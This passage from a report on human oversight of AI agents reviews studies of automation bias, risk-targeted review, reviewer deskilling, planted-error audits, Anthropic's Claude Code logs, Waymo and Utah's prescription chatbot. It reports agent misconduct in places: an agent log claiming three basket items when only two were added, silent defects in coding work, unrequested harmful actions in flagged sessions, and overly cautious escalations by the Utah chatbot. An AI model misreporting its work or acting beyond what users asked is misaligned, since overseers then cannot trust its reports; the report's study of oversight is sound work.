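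Even the best group misjudged more than half of the images that came with bad advice. The experiment compared good advice with bad, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done with no advice. The advice was wrong on 30% of the later images, far more often than anyone would accept from a working system. Reviewers who meet an error once a month may be less wary than these radiologists were.

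*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review, describes a larger simulation that included a baseline without AI. Among its 223 healthcare professionals, correct AI support made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while incorrect support reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline. The review also reports that junior and non-specialist staff agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when the advice is harder to check. Training made a large difference in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a randomised simulation in breast imaging, but the study included only 20 residents, who read written cases.

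Reviewers can also fail by rejecting good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions, though others may have asked the model poor questions.

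Review worked better in a randomised trial of a language model that helps general cardiologists with difficult cases. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that the cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of the model's responses. This figure comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it excludes any fabrications they missed. They usually identified such errors, and doctor and model together made fewer errors overall. Some of the errors were easy to check. In one, the model described a feature of a heart scan that the scan report never mentioned, which a cardiologist could discover by reading the report.

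The difficulty of checking may explain much of the difference between these results. Dratsch's radiologists had no document that could settle how suspicious an image was. A loan officer can check an agent's income figure against the payslip, but she has much less evidence for checking its judgement that an applicant's business is likely to survive. A bank can make the income check easier by showing the payslip next to the proposed figure. Adding the agent's explanation is less promising, because explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice.

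Experiments may also exaggerate how readily professionals adopt a machine's conclusions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, compared notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help with notes by physicians who did not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, and the researchers concluded that the physicians had not simply adopted the chatbot's content. This is some evidence against automation bias in practice. It is weaker evidence that physicians catch errors, because a physician who ignores the chatbot's report also writes an independent note.

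### People who check an agent's work

Checking an agent is harder than checking a single recommendation, because the mistake may be in any of its steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with twelve participants each. The agent browsed the web, displayed its plan and each action, and asked for approval before irreversible steps. In the first study, employees of a large technology firm gave it three tasks at once. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together failed in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve attempts to calculate the savings from annual aquarium passes. These figures include only the errors that got through, so they cannot be used to calculate the share of errors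 that people caught.

In the one failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items as added to the basket, but the basket contained only two. The participant read the log and believed it. A loan officer who approves a change after reading the agent's summary could make the same mistake. Before approving, she needs to see the current record and what it will look like after the change.

Better displays had limited benefits. The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work, and participants found the most errors with a display that listed the task's requirements. The third tested a new interface that showed those requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly improved (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). With only twelve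 participants, the study cannot rule out a useful gain in accuracy. Still, the rise in misplaced confidence suggests that a bank could be misled if it judged a new approval screen by how quickly officers work or how sure they feel.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent that produced correct work, visible failures or silent defects. Here too, participants were often highly confident while missing the silent defects. Many checked the work, but with generic checks that could not have exposed the problem. For example, running a program that calculates interest shows whether it crashes, but to learn whether the interest is right, someone has to work out at least one answer independently.

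*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing only its finished output and need to supervise it while it works. That would give an officer a chance to notice a skipped step, but it would also take far more of her attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that attention is the scarce resource. It compares a guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. Each request tires the reviewer and makes her more likely to approve automatically, so beyond some point extra requests make the system less safe.

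### Sending reviewers to the riskiest cases

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent takes 500 actions a day, ten of them wrong, and that an officer has 100 minutes to review them. If she reviews everything, she has 12 seconds per action and might catch 20% of the errors, or two a day. If software sends her only the 50 riskiest actions, and these include eight of the ten errors, she has two minutes per action and might catch 80% of the eight, or an average of 6.4 a day.

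The gain depends on how well the risk score predicts errors. If the score is no better than chance, the 50 actions contain one error on average and she catches 0.8 a day, fewer than under full review. Targeted review catches more errors than full review in this example only if the selected actions contain more than 2.5 of the ten errors. The other 450 actions go ahead without review, so the bank should also use scope limits to keep them small or reversible.

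Two agents with nearly the same overall accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's, probably because the second system's errors were easier to pick out in advance.

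Breast screening provides a much larger test of targeted review. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to screening with AI support. The AI scored each image from 1 to 10. One radiologist read images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. Radiologists could see the score, but the software hid its marks on suspicious areas until they turned them on at the end of the reading.

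*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results after at least two years of follow-up. Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found by screening as a share of those cancers and interval cancers combined.

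| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists with AI support did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The trial met its main aim of showing that AI support did not raise the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, by more than 20%, since the upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, a drop that could be chance (p = 0.41). Some of the other 65 may be slow cancers that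 radiologists found early, and some may never have harmed the patient. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade tumours confined to the milk ducts, which makes widespread overdiagnosis less likely.

The radiologists were instructed to recall every woman among the 1% with the highest risk scores, except for obvious false alarms. They recalled only 38.9% of these 655 women, so they overruled the AI about 400 times. Hernström and colleagues had also tried to make use of automation bias by showing radiologists the risk score, hoping to make them more alert to cancer in high-risk images and less prone to false alarms in low-risk ones.

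The AI in MASAI recognised patterns in images and changed no records; it was not a language-model agent. Every image still had at least one human reader, and most of the 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year. The trial also introduced the triage, the visible scores and the marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A bank copying the method needs a score that identifies its agent's errors as reliably as MASAI's score identified cancers. Screening programmes can test such a score against biopsies and cancer registries, but a bank may never find out that it wrongly rejected an applicant.

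Another design avoids automation bias by keeping the AI's opinion from the reviewers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each image without seeing the AI's result. Images with a high AI score then went to a meeting of radiologists, even if both readers had passed them. In the study, this performed better than conventional reading. A bank could do something similar by having an officer enter the applicant's income before she sees the agent's figure. This takes nearly as much work as doing that step by hand, so it only makes sense for the riskiest files.

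### Whether reviewers lose their skill

Reviewers may catch fewer errors after a year of relying on AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish clinics. Late in 2021, the clinics introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, and used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Nineteen doctors, with an average of almost 28 years' experience, carried out the examinations.

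Before they began using AI, doctors found at least one cancer or *adenoma* (a growth that can become cancer) in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they did so in 22.4% of 648 patients. This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the type that matters most for cancer, per examination (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

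This study did not test a language-model agent either. It was observational, and the clinics' workload rose between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have examined each patient less thoroughly, and the study has no data on how long the examinations took. The patients in the two periods may also have differed in ways that the adjustment missed.

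The results from days with AI make these explanations more plausible. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on those days, compared with 28.4% before they had AI. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials cited by Budzyń and colleagues, such software raised detection by about 8 percentage points. If the software helped here too, something else lowered detection on all days in the second period. That could be a change in workload or patients, or a loss of skill that the software only partly offset.

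Three months is a short time for such experienced doctors to forget how to find a growth. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused when working without the software. If so, the problem is attention as much as skill, and practice alone might not solve it. By contrast, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, treats that study as a reassuring sign that endoscopists keep learning while using such software.

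The colonoscopy result therefore gives organisations a reason to measure their reviewers' skill, but it is a weak basis for predicting how fast reviewers will lose that skill. A bank could have officers process one loan file in twenty without the agent, and it could then check a sample of the results. This would keep the officers in practice, and over several years the bank could see whether they were getting worse.

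### How to tell whether approval is nominal

Most of these experiments come from medicine and programming, so a bank or a benefits office has to measure its own reviewers. Hsu and colleagues suggest recording how long each approval takes, how often reviewers edit a proposal and how often they reject one. They also recommend checking whether the screen shows which record will change and what the consequences are.

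Each measure can mislead when taken alone. An officer who approves a case in three seconds did not compare a payslip with a tax record, but one who takes three minutes may not have either. The programmers who missed silent defects had spent time on checks that weren't useful. An officer can also edit the wording of every letter without looking at the figures.

A low rejection rate is also ambiguous, which critics can use to argue against approval limits. If an officer approves 99% of an agent's actions, critics can say that she is either redundant, because the agent hardly ever errs, or inattentive, because she lets its errors through. The bank can't tell which from the log alone, but it can find out by using *planted errors*. It inserts proposals it knows are wrong among the real ones and counts how many the officer rejects. Software discards any planted proposal she approves, so it never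 takes effect. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

Suppose two officers each review 1,000 real proposals in a month, approving 990 and correctly rejecting ten. The bank also adds 50 planted errors to each officer's queue that month.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Real proposals approved | 990 | 990 |
| Real proposals rejected | 10 | 10 |
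| Planted errors rejected | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Estimated catch rate | 90% | 20% |
| Estimated real errors by the agent | 11 | 50 |
| Estimated real errors approved | 1 | 40 |

The bank estimates the number of real errors by dividing each officer's ten rejections by her catch rate. Officer A is attentive and has few errors to catch. Under the review rule, whether she is redundant depends on what the ten errors she stopped would have cost. If they were minor, the bank could have her review a sample instead. Officer B is inattentive, and her agent makes nearly five times as many errors as A's. Removing her approval step would let through ten more errors a month, on top of the 40 she already misses.

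Fifty planted errors each are enough to show that these two officers differ in how often they catch errors, because the 95% confidence intervals for their catch rates, about 78% to 97% and 10% to 34%, do not overlap. With only five planted errors each, the intervals would overlap, running from about 28% to over 99% for an officer who rejected four of the five and from under 1% to about 72% for one who rejected one.

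The planted errors also need to resemble the real ones. If the bank plants incomes with an extra zero while the agent's usual mistake is to count a bonus as salary, both officers will look better than they are. Frequent planting may also make officers more alert, because they see errors more often. The measured catch rate would then be higher than in an ordinary month, although a bank that planted errors all year would keep that benefit. An officer could score 100% by rejecting everything, so the bank should also count how many correct proposals she rejects.

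### What approval is for when reviewers miss errors

Critics of human approval are right about having a person confirm every action at speed, the version many organisations would find easiest to adopt. The experiments give little reason to expect that person to catch plausible errors. But they do not show that review is useless. Cardiologists caught most of a language model's fabrications, and the Swedish radiologists found more cancers with 44% fewer readings once the AI directed the second reader to the riskiest images.

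Review targeted by risk supports the harm-reduction claim if it catches more errors than universal review would in the same number of hours. It can also support the continuity claim, because it costs less. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* quotes Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, as saying that many Swedish regions have already started using the method. Breast radiologists are scarce, so a method that needs fewer of them is attractive even to a region that expects no improvement in detection.

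Defenders of approval limits can also argue that a named reviewer is useful even if she catches few errors. A supervisor knows whom to question, and a customer who complains can reach someone with the authority to reopen the case. This argument mainly supports the continuity claim, because a bank that can name a responsible person finds it easier to keep its agent authorised. It supports the harm-reduction claim only to the extent that the reviewer corrects mistakes after a complaint, or checks more carefully because her name is on the decision. A bank could test whether named reviewers check more carefully by planting errors and comparing the share caught by reviewers who sign individually with the share caught by reviewers who approve as an anonymous team.

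It is fair to name a reviewer as responsible for an error only if she could have caught it. If a bank's own tests show that officers who handle 500 requests a day catch one planted error in five, the bank knows that its approval step lets most errors through. A supervisor with those results would have good reason to hold the managers who set the workload responsible for the next wrong payment, whichever officer approved it.

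## Records of autonomous systems in regulated use

Logs and official filings cover months or years of ordinary work, whereas experiments on reviewers usually last hours or weeks and the participants know they are being studied. The records can therefore show which limits people keep and which they switch off. But those limits were not assigned at random, and the company that publishes a log often sells the system it describes.

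### What Anthropic's logs show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers real use of language-model agents in late 2025 and early 2026. It draws on two kinds of data about agents built on Anthropic's Claude models. The first is a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a program or sending a message) from the API that other companies use to build their own agents. The second is sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent, which the company could follow from start to finish.

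Claude itself classified each tool call from the surrounding instructions and conversation. By its classification, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a required approval, and a person took part in some way in 73%. It found that 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

Even 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 actions, and the headline figures don't show how many of those had a safeguard. An organisation could guard 80% of its agent's actions and still leave every irreversible one unguarded. Manual checks found that Claude sometimes wrongly identified human involvement, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human oversight as upper bounds. The estimates may also miss some oversight, because a customer's staff may review the agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

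Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. No other field, including finance, accounted for more than a few percent. Medical work appeared among the riskier groups of actions. Fetching patients' records at users' request, for example, scored 4.4 out of 10 for risk. The sample counts calls, not deployments, so a programming agent that edits a file fifty times counts fifty times as much as a payments agent that makes one transfer. Anthropic also couldn't link API calls into sessions, so it couldn't tell whether a harmless lookup was the first step towards a payment. The 0.8% is therefore a poor guide to agents' use in hospitals or payments departments.

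In the Claude Code data, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for fairly new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong.

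That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may just be users changing a setting they never liked. People who had a bad experience with automatic approval may also have stopped using the product before their 750th session, leaving mostly satisfied users in the experienced group.

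Claude Code also stops on its own. On complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were requests for approval. These stops are a real-product example of the tactic Safin and Balta call escalation. Anthropic acknowledges that the counts don't show whether the agent stopped at the right moments.

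Newer figures suggest that many approvals are a formality. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests but reject 39% of its plans. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Most of the requests are probably for safe commands, so the 97% alone is weak evidence that users approve without thought. The contrast with plans is more informative because it shows that users do object when the agent asks about the direction of the work. This is a reason for banks to ask officers fewer, broader questions, although a programmer may reject a plan out of taste rather than because it contains an error.

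In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing most of these requests with an automated check that blocks risky actions. It had examined sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Because the comparison included only flagged sessions, these rates don't apply to ordinary use. Users also chose between manual approval and the automated check themselves, a model graded the harm, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in interrupting its customers less.

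Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 interactive sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, but these too come from Claude Code. There is still little usage data on agents in banks and hospitals.

### Whether people give agents too little latitude

Anthropic also claims to have found a *deployment overhang*, meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. If this is right, many limits block useful work and prevent little harm. This is the strongest argument against tight limits to come from observing real use.

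METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. In Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic accepts that these figures are not directly comparable. METR's figure is the time a person would need, and an agent may do the same work much faster. The success rate matters even more in a regulated firm. A bank that used all of the model's capability, by letting an agent work alone on loan files it got wrong half the time, would not satisfy its supervisor.

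Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of the longest turns nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly, without jumps when new models came out, which suggests that users were giving more latitude to models that could already handle it, though longer tasks and product improvements would also produce a smooth rise. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter while the number of users doubled, so the measure depends partly on who is using the product.

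The third comes from Anthropic's own staff and is the most useful because it includes results. From August to December, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Less intervention evidently did not prevent better results. However, better models and more practised staff could have caused both changes, since people have less reason to step in when the work is going well.

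The overhang is probably real in programming, though its size is uncertain. This conclusion is harder to extend to regulated work, because a programmer can run code to see whether it works, while checking a legal opinion or a treatment decision may take as much expertise as producing it. Anthropic itself makes this point and expects trust to develop more slowly in such fields.

Like the argument from improving models, this argument counts against approval limits much more than against scope limits. Anthropic advises policymakers not to require a person to approve every action, and suggests asking whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. A bank could follow that advice and keep all its scope limits.

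People may also be giving agents too much freedom on complex tasks, where mistakes are hardest to notice. On the API, a person took part in 87% of the simplest actions but only 67% of the most complex ones, such as hunting for unknown security flaws. People find it impractical to approve each step of a long task.

### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Some systems have acted for years without anyone approving each decision. The most tightly defined is IDx-DR, the retinal screening system that the FDA authorised in 2018. Its manufacturer had to produce the evidence before authorisation, and no one removed an existing approval step in stages.

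That evidence was a trial with 900 patients, in which the system detected 87.2% of cases of the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of patients without it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. If one patient in five had the disease, the system would find about 174 cases in every 1,000 patients, miss about 26, and send about 74 people without the disease to a specialist. The regulator accepted those error rates for a screening test whose worst direct mistake is to tell a patient with the disease to come back in a year.

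The trial had other features that few tests of language-model agents share. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* notes that the researchers registered their plan in advance and tested whether accuracy differed by race, ethnicity or sex. Authorisation was only one of several hurdles. The American Diabetes Association supported autonomous screening in its 2020 standards of care, and the body that measures the quality of US health plans began to count such examinations. The manufacturer accepts liability by contract, an arrangement that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional.

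The later record is disappointing for the continuity claim. The manufacturer reports having the system in more than 1,000 clinics, and a billing code has existed since 2021. Yet the review *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites an analysis of 2019 to 2023 in which fewer than 5% of diabetic patients had any AI-based screening. Strict limits helped make the system acceptable to a regulator, but that acceptance did not bring it into general use.

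The benefit of AI screening also depends on whether patients attend their follow-up appointments. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a randomised trial of AI screening in Rwanda, where 275 of 827 patients needed a referral. Some received the AI's result immediately, and the others waited for a person to grade their images. In the first group, 51.5% went to the referral appointment, compared with 39.6% in the second (p = 0.048). Giving results without waiting for human review led more patients to attend, and a limit requiring human approval would have removed that benefit. Restricting the software would not help the almost half of the first group who still didn't go.

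### Driverless taxis

Waymo's taxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Their autonomy is comparable to tier T4, but they are a harder case than retinal screening because a mistake can kill someone in a second. By June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas.

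| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Average drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over the same distance, while Waymo's cars had about three. Removing the human driver was therefore associated with much less harm, which is evidence against the assumption that reducing harm always requires more human involvement.

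The comparison between Waymo and human drivers covers surface streets but not freeways, and none of the cities gets appreciable snow. Waymo has not driven far enough to give a separate result for deaths. The human drivers include drunk and distracted ones, so the figures show an improvement on current traffic but not necessarily on a careful, sober driver. Waymo raised the human rate for injury crashes because people don't report an estimated 32% of them to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about three quarters.

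Waymo's average safety record combines cities with different results. Its cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco but 65% fewer in Los Angeles, so a good record in one city does not predict the size of the benefit in the next. The cars can also contact a human agent for more information in unusual situations, which is another form of escalation. A company that copied the cars without these staff would have a different system from the one Waymo measured.

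Waymo compiled these figures itself, but they are easier to check than Anthropic's. The crash reports go to the US road safety regulator, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper, reports an earlier version of the figures, covering 56.7 million miles.

Waymo expanded as evidence accumulated. Waymo (2023) reported two police-reportable collisions in its first million miles without a driver. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, against 2.80 for human drivers, over the 7.14 million miles Waymo had driven in three cities by October 2023. That rate is based on only about three crashes, too few to say much about the size of the benefit. The distance has since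 grown 38-fold, and the reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers has gone from 85% to 82%. The two percentages are only roughly comparable because Waymo has refined its human benchmarks, but the advantage clearly did not disappear as the service grew.

Crash statistics come too late to help decide whether to release a new version of the software, so Waymo prepares a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by test results, that the version poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo sets its own criteria for approval. A bank could likewise write a safety case before each release of an agent and publish error rates afterwards, but it would need some equivalent of the crash report for errors that customers never notice.

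### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing a chatbot that renews prescriptions. Its maker, Doctronic, confirms the patient's identity. The chatbot asks about medical history and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It can then send a renewal to a pharmacy or pass the case to a doctor. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) calls it an autonomous agent. The programme went live in December 2025 according to Deseret News (2026), while other accounts give January 2026.

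Some of the chatbot's scope limits are tight. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a licensed professional has already prescribed the drug. It cannot start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* adds that the list of drugs it can renew excludes injectable drugs and those for pain management and ADHD. The list still contains about 190 drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control.

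The approval limit is meant to loosen in stages. In phase one, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Healthesystems says this phase covers the first 250 patients, and that in phase two, which covers the next 1,000, doctors review every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in phase two and a random sample in phase three. Under either account, the patient may have taken the drug before the phase two check. If 3% of renewals were unsuitable, a full review of 1,000 renewals would include about 30 unsuitable ones, and a 10% sample would include about three.

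Accounts also differ on what ends phase one. Becker's Hospital Review gives the threshold as 250 prescriptions in each drug class, rather than 250 patients in total. With 191 drugs on the list, 250 patients would average little more than one per drug, and some drugs might have no reviewed renewals before doctors reduce their oversight. A threshold for each class would give the state much better evidence about drugs that interact dangerously with others.

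The results for the first five months came out in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed 91% of the time. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one doctor approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The AI escalated the other 28% of requests to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 69% of those escalations and considered the rest overly cautious.

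Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend 720 renewals. The first doctor would approve about 655 and question 65. The second would approve about 43 of those, leaving 22 that neither doctor was ready to approve. But no second doctor reviewed the 655, so any case in which the first doctor wrongly agreed with the AI would count as a success. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors. The State of Utah has begun an independent evaluation and says in a presentation that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other.

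About three months into the pilot, the state had received no report of a serious safety incident, according to the assessment in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. This is reassuring about phase one as a whole, but a doctor had authorised every renewal, so it doesn't show that the AI would be safe alone. The doctors' disagreements are better evidence on that question. The assessment also says that outside testers found potential weaknesses under hostile use, and that the state has no robust evidence of benefits yet because it scheduled most of those measurements for the later phases.

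The list of permitted drugs has shrunk during the pilot. The state's presentation lists one removal, while The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, a Russian-language summary of Associated Press reporting, mentions several after complaints about safety, including a drug for irregular heartbeat. Doctronic hopes to add drugs once it has shown that this is safe, and one of its founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more renewals. That would address the overly cautious escalations but also change the behaviour the doctors had reviewed. Under the invalidation rules that Hsu and colleagues propose, at least part of the count would then have to start again.

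Doctors' organisations object more to where the pilot is heading than to its first phase. Eleven members of the state's medical licensing board asked for a halt, and the board's head says that he and his colleagues learned of the programme from the news (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, a 2026 report carried by ABC News). In a letter to the board, the American College of Physicians argues that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. If so, a renewal can be correct on the information the chatbot has and still cause the patient to miss an examination. Comparing the AI's recommendation with a doctor's opinion of the same file would not reveal this.

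Delays also hurt patients. Doctronic's co-founder attributes 125,000 preventable American deaths a year to people not taking their medicines properly, and about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. These figures come from a company with a product to sell, but someone who runs out of blood-pressure tablets is at risk. The state would need to compare the health of the chatbot's users with that of similar patients who renew prescriptions in the usual way to find out whether the chatbot helps. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) calls each agreement of this kind "a controlled test", but the results so far contain no such comparison.

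After seven months, the pilot was still in phase one. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets a twelve-month term, so the first year may end with little or no experience of renewals without a doctor's review. The company has a strong reason to move past phase one, because reviewing every renewal limits how much time doctors save. It expects to reach full automation soon, and one founder imagines each doctor managing thousands more patients. But the state has not yet learned from phase one how the AI performs when nobody catches its mistakes, which gives it a reason to wait.

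### Does narrow scope make autonomy last?

Card-fraud screening has probably acted without case-by-case approval for longer than any of these systems, but its public record is the sparsest. Hsu and colleagues would want evidence that a T4 system like this can halt dangerous actions, contain the damage and recover, but give no figures for its errors. Banks know how much fraud they suffer but rarely publish how many honest purchases they decline, and a customer whose card is wrongly declined may use another one rather than report the error.

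| System | Domain and limits | Evidence before people stepped back | Outcomes | Time without case-by-case approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | One disease, one type of image; can only refer or rescreen | Preregistered trial with 900 patients | Accurate in the trial; AI screening still rare | Since 2018 |
| Waymo | Passenger trips in five US areas; remote staff can help | Company's safety case, then crash data as it expanded | 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers | First million miles by early 2023 |
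| Doctronic in Utah | Renewals of about 190 drugs | Doctors review every renewal in phase one | Doctors agreed with 91% of proposed renewals | None by July 2026 |
| Card-fraud screening | Approves or declines payments within the bank's rules | Set by each bank, mostly unpublished | No comparable public figures | Decades |

The three systems that have kept their autonomy each do one job. The Utah chatbot has a broader medical task and had not yet received autonomy. This fits the view that narrow scope makes autonomy safe and therefore lasting. But Waymo's taxis are narrow only in some respects. They only drive, but city streets present more unexpected situations than retinal photographs do.

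Narrow systems might also last because they are cheaper to test. A trial with 900 patients could answer one question about one disease. An agent that treats every eye disease would need many such trials, and a company might abandon it without anyone learning whether it was dangerous. If so, a scope limit keeps a system in use by making testing affordable, and it reduces harm only if the tests keep bad systems out.

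Authorities may also refuse broad systems from the start. In an invented example, a regulator receives applications for 40 narrow systems and 40 broad ones that are equally safe. It authorises 20 of the narrow ones and four of the broad ones, and a quarter of each group then fails. Of the 18 systems that survive, 15 are narrow, although narrowness did nothing to prevent failure. Failure rates after authorisation, which are the same in both groups, are a better comparison, but in practice hardly any broad systems have been authorised.

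*Survivorship bias* is the related mistake of drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted. If ten driverless taxi services each had a 30% chance every year of a serious accident that would close the service, three or four would probably still be running after three years, all without a serious accident. Someone who examined only those would conclude that driverless taxis were very safe, even though each service still had a 30% chance of a serious accident in the coming year.

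Waymo had about 182 injury crashes where human drivers would have had more than 1,000, a difference too large to be explained by luck. This record is good evidence about Waymo but much weaker evidence about driverless taxis in general, because it excludes the miles driven by Cruise, a rival that no longer runs a taxi service. Records of fraud systems and medical software may similarly leave out systems that banks quietly replaced and software that never completed a trial.

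Following one system as its limits change avoids part of this problem. Waymo expanded from three cities to five and kept nearly all of its advantage over human drivers, which suggests that a company can loosen a system's limits safely if it collects evidence as it does so. But Waymo chose when and where to expand, and presumably picked places where it expected to do well.

Utah could learn more by choosing partly at random which drugs lose advance review first. When the state is ready for phase two, it could divide the drugs into classes of similar risk and draw lots among them. For six months, doctors would still check every renewal in the remaining classes before it went out. Independent doctors would then judge a sample from both groups without knowing which renewals had received advance review. If unsuitable renewals were equally common in both groups, advance review would have been adding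 cost without preventing errors. If they were more common without advance review, the state would know roughly how many errors it prevents and could compare that with the delays it causes.

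## What firms report about limits and their cost

Logs record what an agent did and when somebody interrupted it, but they seldom show why the firm limited the agent. For that, researchers have to ask the people who build and run agents, as they did in several surveys in 2025 and 2026. Consultants have also published estimates of what human oversight costs.

### Why developers limit the agents they deploy

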